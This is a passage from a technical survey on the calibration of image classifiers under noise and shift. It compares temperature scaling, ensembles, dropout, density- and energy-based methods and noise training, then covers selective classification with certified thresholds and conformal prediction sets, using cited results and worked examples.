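On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the lower quartile of calibration error by 46% but the upper quartile by only 21%, so it helped less where calibration was worse. The ensemble lowered the upper quartile by 68%. These figures combine noise with blur, weather and digital corruptions. Both networks are also old designs.

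Temperature scaling helped even less with satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. They kept the encoders fixed, trained a linear classifier on the features, and fitted the temperature once on 400 clean images. Under synthetic cloud at level 3 of 5, temperature scaling raised mean ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the eight encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for seven encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

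These averages combine opposite effects on individual encoders. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Prithvi, a satellite encoder, by 0.066 but raised that of Swin-Tiny, a general-purpose encoder, by 0.069. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated encoder under this cloud, with an ECE of 0.09. Scaling may have removed useful underconfidence, as it did with EVA on ImageNet-C.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested sensor noise, a mixture of shot noise and Gaussian read-out noise, but they report results for the corrections only on cloud. The noise did more damage than cloud when neither was corrected. At noise level 3, mean accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.15, and mean ECE was 0.69 for the satellite encoders and 0.43 for the general ones.

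### A brain-scan study with a different result

A small 2025 study, *Evaluating Temperature Scaling Calibration Effectiveness for CNNs under Varying Noise Levels*, seems to contradict these findings. Chanda, Choudhury and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers to tell brain scans with a tumour from normal ones. They added Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper, speckle or uniform noise to the test scans, in 19 settings, and concluded that temperature scaling significantly lowers ECE in all of them.

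Their own figures are less favourable, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling in 12 settings, staying the same in two and rising in five. Most of the changes were smaller than 0.01, or about nine scans out of 921.

They say they fitted the temperature on an independent validation set, but not whether that set contained noise. The temperatures they list for the 19 settings range from 1.175 to 1.581. A single fit on clean scans would have given the same temperature for every setting, so they apparently refitted it for each kind and strength of noise. This is much easier than correcting confidence under noise that nobody anticipated.

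The predicted labels also changed. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the network missed 7 tumours before scaling and 15 after. Dividing the logits by a positive number cannot change the predicted labels, so something else must have differed between the two measurements. That difference may also explain part of the change in ECE.

Accuracy fell only from 98% on clean scans to about 95% in the worst setting, so confidence needed to fall only slightly to match. The study is weak evidence that refitting the temperature helps under mild noise, and it does not show that a temperature fitted on clean images would have worked.

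Refitting the temperature is reasonable when the noise is known in advance. A camera operator could collect labelled images at several light levels, fit a temperature for each level, and use the camera's exposure setting to select one. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a simpler variant that randomly alters the calibration images before fitting a single temperature. They point out that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble those in the images the system later processes.

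### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Each network processes the image, and the system averages their softmax outputs.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Network B | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Network C | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
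| Average | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The networks have a mean confidence of 0.90, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.62 because they disagree about the label. With $p_k^{(m)}$ for the probability that network $m$ gives class $k$, and $M$ networks, it is always true that

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

Averaging the networks' predicted probabilities never raises confidence above the members' mean, and it lowers confidence below that mean whenever no class is a top choice of every network. Networks trained on the same photographs tend to agree on similar photographs. They can disagree more on noisy images, where their training does not determine the answer.

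If noise pushes all of them towards the same wrong label, as it pushed both AlexNet and GoogLeNet towards "bottle", averaging gives no protection.

In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments, ensembles had the lowest median ECE and the best accuracy on ImageNet under corruption. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. An ensemble of ten networks requires ten times the computation and storage of one network. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly.

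Ensembles helped much less in Lehmann and colleagues' tests, probably because the five members shared an encoder and differed only in the final linear classifier, so they all received the same damaged features. Under level 3 cloud, the listed changes average to an ECE reduction of about 0.04 for the satellite encoders, from 0.40, and less than 0.01 for the general ones. For Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at level 3 but raised it by 0.027 at level 5. Such an ensemble takes little compute, but its members share the layers where most of the disagreement that full ensembles rely on would have to arise.

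They also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which in effect averages over many decision boundaries that fit the training data. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but raised it on clean images from about 0.036 to about 0.108.

### When to calibrate an ensemble

Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles on more realistic changes, such as a different scanner for mammograms, a different stain for tissue slides and new locations for wildlife photographs. They trained 420 models for eight tasks but did not add noise, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

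Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted images. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower ECE under shift, while applying it to the averaged output gave lower ECE on familiar images in several tasks.

The inequality above suggests a reason. Suppose each ensemble member has an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.90 on clean images. Averaging might raise accuracy to 0.92 and lower mean confidence to 0.87, leaving the ensemble underconfident by 0.05. Fitting a temperature to the averaged output then raises mean confidence to 0.92. This calibrates the ensemble on clean images but removes the underconfidence that would have offset some of the overconfidence under shift.

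### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's features to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same image through the network many times and averages the outputs. Each pass uses a slightly different network, so the result resembles an ensemble but requires storing only one network. Computation still grows with the number of passes. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but found that the benefit levelled off after about five.

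On ImageNet, dropout reduced median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043, a better result than temperature scaling. But it raised the median Brier score, summed over the classes, from the uncorrected network's 0.733 to 0.754, while the ensemble scored 0.667. Dropout brought confidence closer to accuracy but made the probabilities worse overall. On CIFAR-10, it improved both measures, lowering the Brier score from 0.425 to 0.349.

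Restricting dropout to the last layer greatly reduces the computation needed for repeated passes, because the system runs the rest of the network only once. With this method, median ECE fell to 0.071 on ImageNet, about the same as with temperature scaling, but rose from 0.127 to 0.136 on CIFAR-10.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, replace a trained transformer's sequence of blocks with one smaller network that they apply repeatedly. At each step, the network draws the next features from a normal distribution, so uncertainty in early features carries through to the output. It has 2.7 million parameters, compared with 6.24 million in the original vision transformer, and they report that it is better calibrated and more accurate than the original on CIFAR-10.

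### A separate temperature for each image

A temperature that depends on the image can rise with the noise. Density-aware calibration sets it by measuring how far the image's features lie from those of the nearest training images, at several layers of the network. As a simplified version, take

$$T(x) = a + b\,d(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance and $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a clean photograph at distance 1 gets a temperature of 1.5 and a noisy one at distance 6 gets 4. For the photograph of a cat that noise had turned into a dog, with logits of 2, 9 and 1, a temperature of 4 lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.76. A fixed temperature of 1.5 would have left it at 0.99.

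The method leaves the network unchanged, but it requires storing features from the training images and searching them for every new image. The method also relies on noise moving an image's features away from the training data. If noise moves the features of a cat image in among those of dog images, the distance stays small and so does the temperature.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that density-aware calibration improved calibration substantially on mammograms but made little difference on everyday photographs or chest X-rays. It made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some other corrections.

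Energy-based calibration needs no search, because it derives the temperature from the logits themselves. It uses the energy

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Unlike the softmax output, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. The logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have an energy of $-2.4$. Subtracting 10 from each raises the energy to 7.6, which suggests that no class has much support. It can therefore make sense to use a higher temperature when the energy is high.

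Noise that weakens the evidence raises the energy. In the earlier cat example, the clean photograph's logits of 8, 3 and 1 have an energy of $-8.0$, and the weakened logits of 4, 3 and 2.5 have an energy of $-4.5$. But the misleading logits of 2, 9 and 1 have an energy of $-9.0$, lower than the clean photograph's, so a correction based on energy would not lower the confidence in "dog", the mistake that most needs correcting.

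According to Roschewitz and colleagues, energy-based calibration performed best on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C in its designers' tests when combined with density-aware calibration. The combination makes sense because distance might detect a misleading image that energy misses. On natural shifts, however, much of the apparent advantage of energy-based calibration came from the images used to fit it.

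### Calibration with unrelated images

Energy-based calibration normally requires some images unrelated to the task, and Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures. To make the comparison fair, they added the same photographs to the calibration images for ordinary temperature scaling, which then did at least as well as energy-based calibration. They found no significant difference between the methods once all of them had access to the textures.

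A texture belongs to none of the classes, so a good fit requires low confidence on it, which raises the temperature. For single models, this improved calibration under shift in all eight tasks, even for medical images that look nothing like the textures. A texture set about a tenth the size of the ordinary calibration set gave a good balance in most cases, and the method adds no computation when the system classifies an image.

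Plain temperature scaling still produces a single fixed temperature, though a higher one, so it cannot make confidence follow accuracy as noise grows. The higher temperature lowers confidence from the start, so accuracy has to fall further before the classifier becomes overconfident. It also makes the classifier underconfident on ordinary images, where Roschewitz and colleagues found higher ECE in several tasks.

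The textures often made ensembles worse, on both shifted and familiar images. Averaging had probably already lowered their confidence, and the higher temperature then lowered it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each ensemble member. They got their best overall results by doing this with members fine-tuned from foundation models.

Some training methods also reduce confidence directly. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class slightly below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.05, the true class gets a target of 0.955 and each other class gets 0.005. Entropy regularisation rewards spreading probability over several classes. Models trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tasks when their confidence was not corrected after training. With such a correction, no training loss was consistently better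 than the standard one.

### Training on noise

Another approach is to show the network noise during training. The simplest version uses pictures of pure noise and trains the network to give every class the same probability. One suitable loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(u)$$

where $x$ is a photograph with label $y$, $u$ is a noise image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every class gets $1/K$. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, it is 2.30 for equal probabilities and 4.15 for an output that gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Training takes longer because of the extra images, but classifying an image costs the same as before.

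Hein and colleagues successfully trained networks to give low confidence on pure noise, but that result is little evidence of how confidence will change on a photograph with moderate noise. The loss sets targets for clean photographs and for pure noise, but not for noisy photographs in between. A network could therefore learn to recognise pure noise and remain overconfident on a grainy photograph.

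Training on noisy photographs with their true labels fills this gap. The usual training loss, negative log-likelihood, is a proper scoring rule, so the network minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probabilities at every noise level in the training set. To do this, it has to infer how noisy each image is. A single measurement, as in the two-class model, gives little information about the noise level, but an image has many pixels. The spread of 1,000 pixels in an evenly grey area gives the standard deviation of Gaussian noise to within about 2%. A network could therefore learn to lower its confidence by the right amount, at least for the kinds of noise it has trained on.

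The brain-scan study by Chanda and colleagues gives some support for training with noise. The alterations they made to their training scans included added noise, and ECE was at most 0.021 in every noise setting, even before temperature scaling. However, they did not train a second network without noise, so the contribution of the noise training is unknown. The task had only two classes and may have been easy, which could also explain the low ECE.

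Researchers reserve the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C for testing, so results on the benchmark usually come from models trained without them. An engineer working with a particular camera doesn't need to follow that rule and can train on noise measured from the camera. Testing calibration still requires noisy images that were not used in training.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C in 2026

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods without using the test corruptions. Their own method, FGR, removes fine detail from some of the training images. It divides each of these images into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds away most of the fine ones, much as JPEG compression does.

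Such training should make the network rely more on coarse shapes, which noise affects less. The average of 64 pixels has an eighth of the noise in a single pixel, so a pattern that covers a whole block stays visible at noise levels that make individual pixels unreliable.

Removing detail makes the network underconfident on clean images, and FGR limits this by changing the training steps. Each step normally follows $g$, the gradient of the main loss. FGR also computes $h$, the gradient of a calibration loss on unfiltered images. If the two conflict, meaning that $g \cdot h$ is negative, it uses

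$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

For $g = (3, -1)$ and $h = (0, 2)$, this gives $(3, 0)$, which removes only the part of the step that would have worsened calibration. Training takes 18% longer, and classification requires no extra computation.

The table gives results for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, averaged over 15 corruptions at five severity levels. Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and AugMix trains on blends of randomly altered copies of one image.

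| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.1% | 23.5% | 17.2% |
| Label smoothing | 73.7% | 16.4% | 18.4% |
| Mixup | 75.4% | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| AugMix | 82.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| FGR | 75.1% | 9.0% | 9.9% |

FGR had the lowest ECE without temperature scaling, but AugMix with temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE and was much more accurate. Temperature scaling increased ECE after label smoothing, Mixup and FGR, probably because these networks were underconfident on clean images and the fitted temperature raised their confidence, as it did for EVA.

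A further experiment helps to distinguish underconfidence on clean images from confidence that falls with accuracy. With filtering but no change to the training steps, ECE was 11.5% on clean images and 9.8% on corrupted ones, so much of the apparent robustness could have come from initial underconfidence. With the full method, ECE was only 0.65% on clean images and 6.8% on corrupted ones, while accuracy fell by about 20 points. If the calibration errors under corruption were all towards overconfidence, the network lost 0.6 to 0.7 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. Without filtering, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 0.2 points.

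Pretraining had a larger effect than FGR. A small vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, reached 90.2% accuracy and an ECE of 5.5% on the corrupted images, already better than DenseNet-121 with FGR. FGR reduced its ECE to 2.8%, and dual focal loss, a simpler method, reduced it to 2.6%. Dual focal loss multiplies the usual loss by $(1 - p_y + p_j)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class, $p_j$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes, and $\gamma$ is a chosen exponent. The factor approaches zero once the true class is far ahead, so training stops pushing the true class's probability towards 1.

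These are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they do not show how any network behaves under noise alone. At least one method that did well on CIFAR-10-C also made results worse on real images. On tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data, AugMix reduced accuracy from 86.8% to 71.0% and raised ECE from 12.2% to 17.0%, whereas FGR had an ECE of 2.4%.

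## Abstaining instead of making a confident error

Well-calibrated confidence does not restore the details that noise has removed, so a system still needs a rule for images it classifies with low confidence. The simplest rule is to abstain and leave those images to a person or another sensor.

### Answer rate and selective risk

A selective classifier has two parts: a predictor $f$, which labels every image, and a rule $g$, which determines whether the system gives out that label. The usual rule compares the confidence $\hat{p}(x)$ with a threshold $t$:

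$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (answer)} & \text{if } \hat{p}(x) \ge t \\ 0 \text{ (abstain)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer rate $\phi$ is the share of images that the system answers, and the selective risk $R$ is the error rate among them:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\, g(x)\big]}{\phi}$$

Selective risk is undefined when a system abstains on every input. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of abstention on CIFAR-10, never replaces the undefined value with zero, which would make a system that always abstains look perfect.

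In an example with invented figures, two models both use a threshold of 0.8, and each processes 1,000 clean images and 1,000 noisy ones. They give the same results on the clean images.

| | Answered | Wrong answers | Right answers | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, either model | 900 | 18 | 882 | 90% | 2% |
| Noisy images, model A | 500 | 75 | 425 | 50% | 15% |
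| Noisy images, model B | 250 | 5 | 245 | 25% | 2% |

Every wrong answer in the table had a confidence of at least 0.8, so it counts as a confident misclassification. Under noise, model A gives answers for 400 fewer images but makes four times as many confident misclassifications. Model B makes only 5, and its selective risk stays at 2%.

Model B leaves 750 images to a person, while model A leaves 500. Model A therefore labels 250 more images, getting 180 more right and 70 more wrong. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with an abstention.

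The table doesn't show that model B is better at recognising its mistakes, because model A might also make just 5 errors if its threshold were raised until it answered only 250 noisy images. A fair comparison requires the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against answer rate (called coverage in the literature) across all thresholds. Gogulapati's results give five points on this curve for a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 92.92% on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

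| Answer rate | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 8 | 43 | 98 | 283 | 708 |
| Selective risk | 0.16% | 0.61% | 1.23% | 3.14% | 7.08% |

The least confident tenth of the images contains 425 of the 708 errors, so abstaining on that tenth more than halves the selective risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all answer rates. Here it is 0.86%, and lower is better.

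### Ranking and calibration

Abstention draws on two separate abilities, ranking and calibration. Ranking means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and calibration means giving confidence the correct numerical value. According to *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022), combining the outputs of several sensors requires calibrated values, whereas some other uses require only a reliable ranking.

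A model can have either ability without the other, as four predictions show.

| Image | Label | Confidence, model that only ranks | Confidence, model that is only calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The model that only ranks has a perfect AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.975 would give two right answers and no errors. But its mean confidence is 0.975 and its accuracy is 0.50, so a threshold of 0.8 lets both errors through. The other model is calibrated, since it is right half the time at a confidence of 0.50, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.8 it makes no errors because it never answers.

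If the noise changes and the threshold stays fixed, confidence has to be calibrated at every noise level. The number of images the system can classify without abstaining, at a given risk, then depends on how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. An operator who could reset the threshold for each noise level would need only good ranking.

The two-class model with one measurement illustrates this. Its ranking is the best possible at every noise level, because a label is always more likely to be right when the measurement is farther from zero. If the classifier built for $\sigma = 0.5$ answers only when its confidence is at least 0.99, it gives these results:

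| Test noise $\sigma$ | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 27% |

An operator who monitored only the answer rate would notice nothing. With the temperature set to 16, the correct value for $\sigma = 2$, the classifier would answer only about 2 in 100,000 measurements at the same threshold. This is appropriate because almost no measurement at this noise level supports a label with 99% certainty. Lowering the threshold to 0.86 would give an answer rate of about 10% and a selective risk of about 10%.

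Calibration doesn't keep the selective risk constant, but it does limit it. If confidence is calibrated, the selective risk equals one minus the mean confidence of the answers. Every answer has a confidence of at least $t$, so

$$R \le 1 - t$$

at any noise level. With $t = 0.8$ the limit is 20%, so model A in the 1,000-image example could be perfectly calibrated and still have a selective risk of 15%. An operator who can accept at most 2% needs a threshold of 0.98 as well as a calibrated model.

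In Gogulapati's experiments, a change that slightly lowered calibration error made the ranking of images worse. Two scores estimated the probability of an error. The first combined the largest softmax probability with the entropy of the output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. The second also used the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. Adding the distance lowered the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.019, a difference that Gogulapati considers too small to mean much, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. The 5,000 images rated safest included 34 errors with the distance and only 8 without it.

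### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator often needs a threshold that meets a requirement, such as at most 5% errors among the answers. If the operator picks the threshold where the selective risk on some labelled images reaches 5%, the error rate on new images may be higher, because the labelled images may happen to be easy. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a method that accounts for this possibility. They prefer a target error rate to a threshold derived from costs because costs can be hard to state, such as the cost of disengaging an autopilot.

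The method requires $m$ labelled images that played no part in training. A program sorts them by confidence and tries a threshold near the middle. It counts the $n$ images above the threshold and the $e$ errors among them, then solves this equation for $b$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ errors or fewer in $n$ answers if the true error rate is $b$. The solution is therefore the error rate at which a result this good would have a probability of only $\delta/k$. If $b$ is below the target, the program tries a lower threshold, so that the classifier answers more images; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps are enough, or 13 for 5,000 images. The operator chooses $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The program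 divides it by $k$ because any of the $k$ thresholds might look good by chance.

If there are no errors, the equation becomes $(1-b)^n = \delta/k$. With $\delta/k = 0.001$, 100 error-free answers guarantee only that the selective risk is below 6.7%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 688 error-free answers, so a strict target requires many labelled images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a VGG-16 network with an accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10. They used about 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, with $\delta = 0.001$. For a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. The error rate on the test images stayed below the bound for all six targets.

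The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence. An overconfident network may get a threshold of 0.9999 where another gets 0.8. If the score ranks images badly, the guarantee still holds, but the network answers less often. When a network answered 60% of ImageNet images, Geifman and El-Yaniv measured a selective risk of 10% if they ranked the images by softmax confidence, and more than 20% if they ranked them by how much the output varied over repeated passes with dropout.

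Gogulapati applied the same kind of bound with far fewer labelled images. Gogulapati fixed all candidate thresholds in advance and required the bounds to hold simultaneously, with 95% confidence, for 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images. The table gives the share of test images answered at a target of 5%.

| Calibration images | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
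| Entropy | 70.84% | 80.56% | 84.82% |
| Softmax probability, entropy and distance | no valid threshold | 67.67% | 80.61% |

The entropy rule accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images. The network misclassified 15 of these, an error rate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 4.03%. On the test set, the system answered 8,482 of 10,000 images and got 174 wrong, a selective risk of 2.05%. It abstained on the other 1,518, although the network had labelled 984 of them correctly. The selective risk is well below the 5% target because the bound has to hold for 315 rules at once, which makes the system abstain more often. Ranking by the largest softmax probability gave almost the same result, with an answer rate of 84.80%.

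The study trained the network only once, so it can't show how much these figures would vary between training runs. The gap between entropy and the score with distance is large enough that this matters little there, but it rules out any conclusion about how entropy compares with softmax probability.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to noise

*ShiftGuard* used only clean images. Its bound assumes that the calibration images and the later images are independent draws from the same population. The 15 errors among 846 answers are evidence about clean images whose entropy is below the threshold. Noise changes which images fall below that threshold and how often their labels are wrong. The calculation uses only the calibration images, so the bound would remain 4.03% however noisy the later images were. Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data.

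Model A from the 1,000-image example shows how large the gap can be. On clean images it made 18 errors in 900 answers. For a single threshold fixed in advance, that puts an upper bound of about 3% on its selective risk, with 95% confidence. On noisy images, its selective risk at the same threshold is 15%. If half of the incoming images are noisy, it makes 93 errors in 1,400 answers, or 6.6%. Model B makes 23 errors in 1,150 answers, or 2%, which is within the bound, but only because its confidence fell far enough under noise. Tests on clean images could not have guaranteed that drop.

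To get a guarantee for noisy images, an operator has to calibrate on noisy images. If the system can measure the noise level, the operator can certify a separate threshold for each level, as with temperatures, but this requires labelling hundreds of images per level. Otherwise, the operator can calibrate on a mixture that matches the expected conditions. The guarantee then covers only the average risk over that mixture, which can be 6.6% even when the risk on the noisy half is 15%. The conformal guarantees for prediction sets depend on a similar match between calibration and operating conditions.

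### Selection scores on corrupted images

Two studies have compared how well different scores rank answers when some of the images are corrupted. Both average over many types of corruption, so neither shows the effect of noise alone.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) tested a version of EVA that was 88.76% accurate on clean ImageNet images. They then added copies of the images with 19 corruptions at level 3. Besides the usual scores, they tested the logit margin, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. The table gives the average selective risk.

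| Score | Clean images, all answer rates | Clean and corrupted, all answer rates | Clean and corrupted, answer rates up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39% | 4.77% | 0.24% |
| Largest softmax probability | 3.38% | 5.93% | 4.52% |
| Entropy | 4.04% | 7.00% | 6.24% |
| Energy | 6.90% | 11.1% | 12.8% |

The last column covers the safest images according to each score. With softmax probability, the average risk there was 4.52%, compared with 3.66% over answer rates up to 50%. Raising the threshold further would therefore have made this system less reliable. The same pattern appeared on clean images, where the average risk was 3.20% for answer rates up to 10% and 2.36% for answer rates up to 50%, so corruption was not the cause.

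The margin can rank images differently from softmax confidence because it uses only the top two logits, while softmax confidence depends on the logits of every class.

| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 0.5$ | Margin at $T = 1$ | Margin at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2 | 4 |
| 4, 2.5, −2 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3 |

At $T = 1$, the image with a fox logit of −2 has the higher confidence, but at $T = 0.5$ it has the lower. Temperature scaling can therefore change which images the system answers, even though it changes neither their labels nor the order of their margins.

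The margin is not always better than softmax probability. On photographs from wildlife cameras, including some from new locations, Liang and colleagues found almost the same average risk for both (10.0% for the margin and 10.1% for softmax probability). At answer rates up to 10%, softmax probability was slightly better, with a risk of 1.38% against 1.84% for the margin.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, used corruptions at level 5, the strongest, again mixed with clean images. They also tested a distance score, which compares how close an image's features are to those of training images the network classified correctly with how close they are to those of training images it misclassified. The table gives the average selective risk over all answer rates, first on clean images and then on the mixture.

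| Network | Softmax probability | Logit margin | Margin plus distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 3.32%, 6.41% | 2.33%, 5.50% | 2.26%, 5.12% |
| CLIP | 9.08%, 15.1% | 4.83%, 12.6% | 4.13%, 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.67%, 22.6% | 8.61%, 22.4% | 8.33%, 21.9% |

The choice of score made a clear difference for CLIP but little for ResNet-50, where the network mattered far more. Energy was the worst logit-based score on all three networks. On CLIP with corrupted images, it was worse than choosing at random which images to answer.

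Heng and Soh derive their distance score from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that the best possible score is the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of images the network classifies correctly and $p_w$ that of images it gets wrong. With $\pi$ for the overall accuracy and $q(x)$ for the probability that the label of image $x$ is right, Bayes' rule gives

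$$\frac{q(x)}{1 - q(x)} = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

Confidence that equals $q(x)$ for every image therefore also gives the best ranking. This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration. The model with four confidences of 0.50 is calibrated, but its confidence does not rank the images at all.

The formula also shows why even the best ranking doesn't justify a fixed threshold. If an image has a ratio of 11 and the overall accuracy is 0.9, the odds that its label is right are $11 \times 9 = 99$, a probability of 0.99. If noise lowers the accuracy to 0.5 and the ratio stays at 11, the probability falls to 0.92, so an error is about eight times as likely at the same score.

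Heng and Soh also report a normalised risk, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For ResNet-50 with softmax probability, it was 0.248 on clean images and 0.203 on the mixture. For EVA with the logit margin, it was 0.161 and 0.163. The average selective risk therefore seems to have risen because the networks made more mistakes, since the ranking did not get noticeably worse. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, ResNet-50's calibration error rose steadily with severity. However, the clean images in the mixture make ranking easier, because a score that is merely lower on corrupted images already separates many wrong answers from right ones, even if it doesn't separate them among the corrupted images.

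Neither study tested a threshold chosen in advance. The average selective risk covers all answer rates, so it describes what an operator could achieve with the right threshold, and Liang and colleagues leave the choice of that threshold to future work. A margin of 5 has no fixed error rate, and the same margin may give 2% errors on clean images but 15% on noisy ones. An operator using the margin with a noisy camera therefore has to set the threshold on labelled images from that camera, at the noise levels expected in use.

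## Prediction sets that grow with noise

When a system abstains, the person who takes over gets no label, even if the network had narrowed a thousand classes down to three. A prediction set, which is a list of labels meant to contain the true one, keeps that information. Its length can vary from image to image. Split conformal prediction is the standard way to build such sets so that a chosen share of them, called the set coverage, contains the true label.

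### From nine scores to a set

The method needs a trained classifier and some labelled images that played no part in training. In the version that Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, apply to photographs, each calibration image gets the score $1 - p_y$, which is high if the network gave the true label a low probability $p_y$. The operator chooses an error allowance $\alpha$, sorts the $n$ scores, and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $q$, with

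$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a new image $x$, the system returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q\,\}$$

Suppose nine calibration images have the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95, and the operator allows a 20% error rate. Then $k = 10 \times 0.8 = 8$, and the eighth smallest score is 0.70. The prediction set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

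| Photograph of a cat | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | cat |
| Noisy, evidence weakened | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | cat, dog |
| Noisier still | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | cat, dog, fox |
| Noisy, evidence misleading | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 | dog |

The guarantee is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and it holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, which means that every order of the ten images is equally likely. The true label's score on the new image is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The true label is in the set whenever that rank is eight or lower, which has a probability of 8 in 10. With an allowance of 5%, $k$ would be 10. There is no tenth calibration score, so the method would have to return every label.

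Like the certified thresholds for abstention, prediction sets do not require calibrated confidence. A poor network gets a high threshold and large sets, but the coverage still holds.

However, the 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Long and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times with a ResNet-152 on clean ImageNet images, each time with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%. Mean set coverage was 0.901, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave a coverage of 90% or more. An operator has just one calibration set and may want to know that it is a good one. Long and colleagues therefore also test a two-level guarantee, under which at least a share $1 - \beta$ of calibration sets must reach the target. One way to get it is to take the threshold further up the sorted list, at the level

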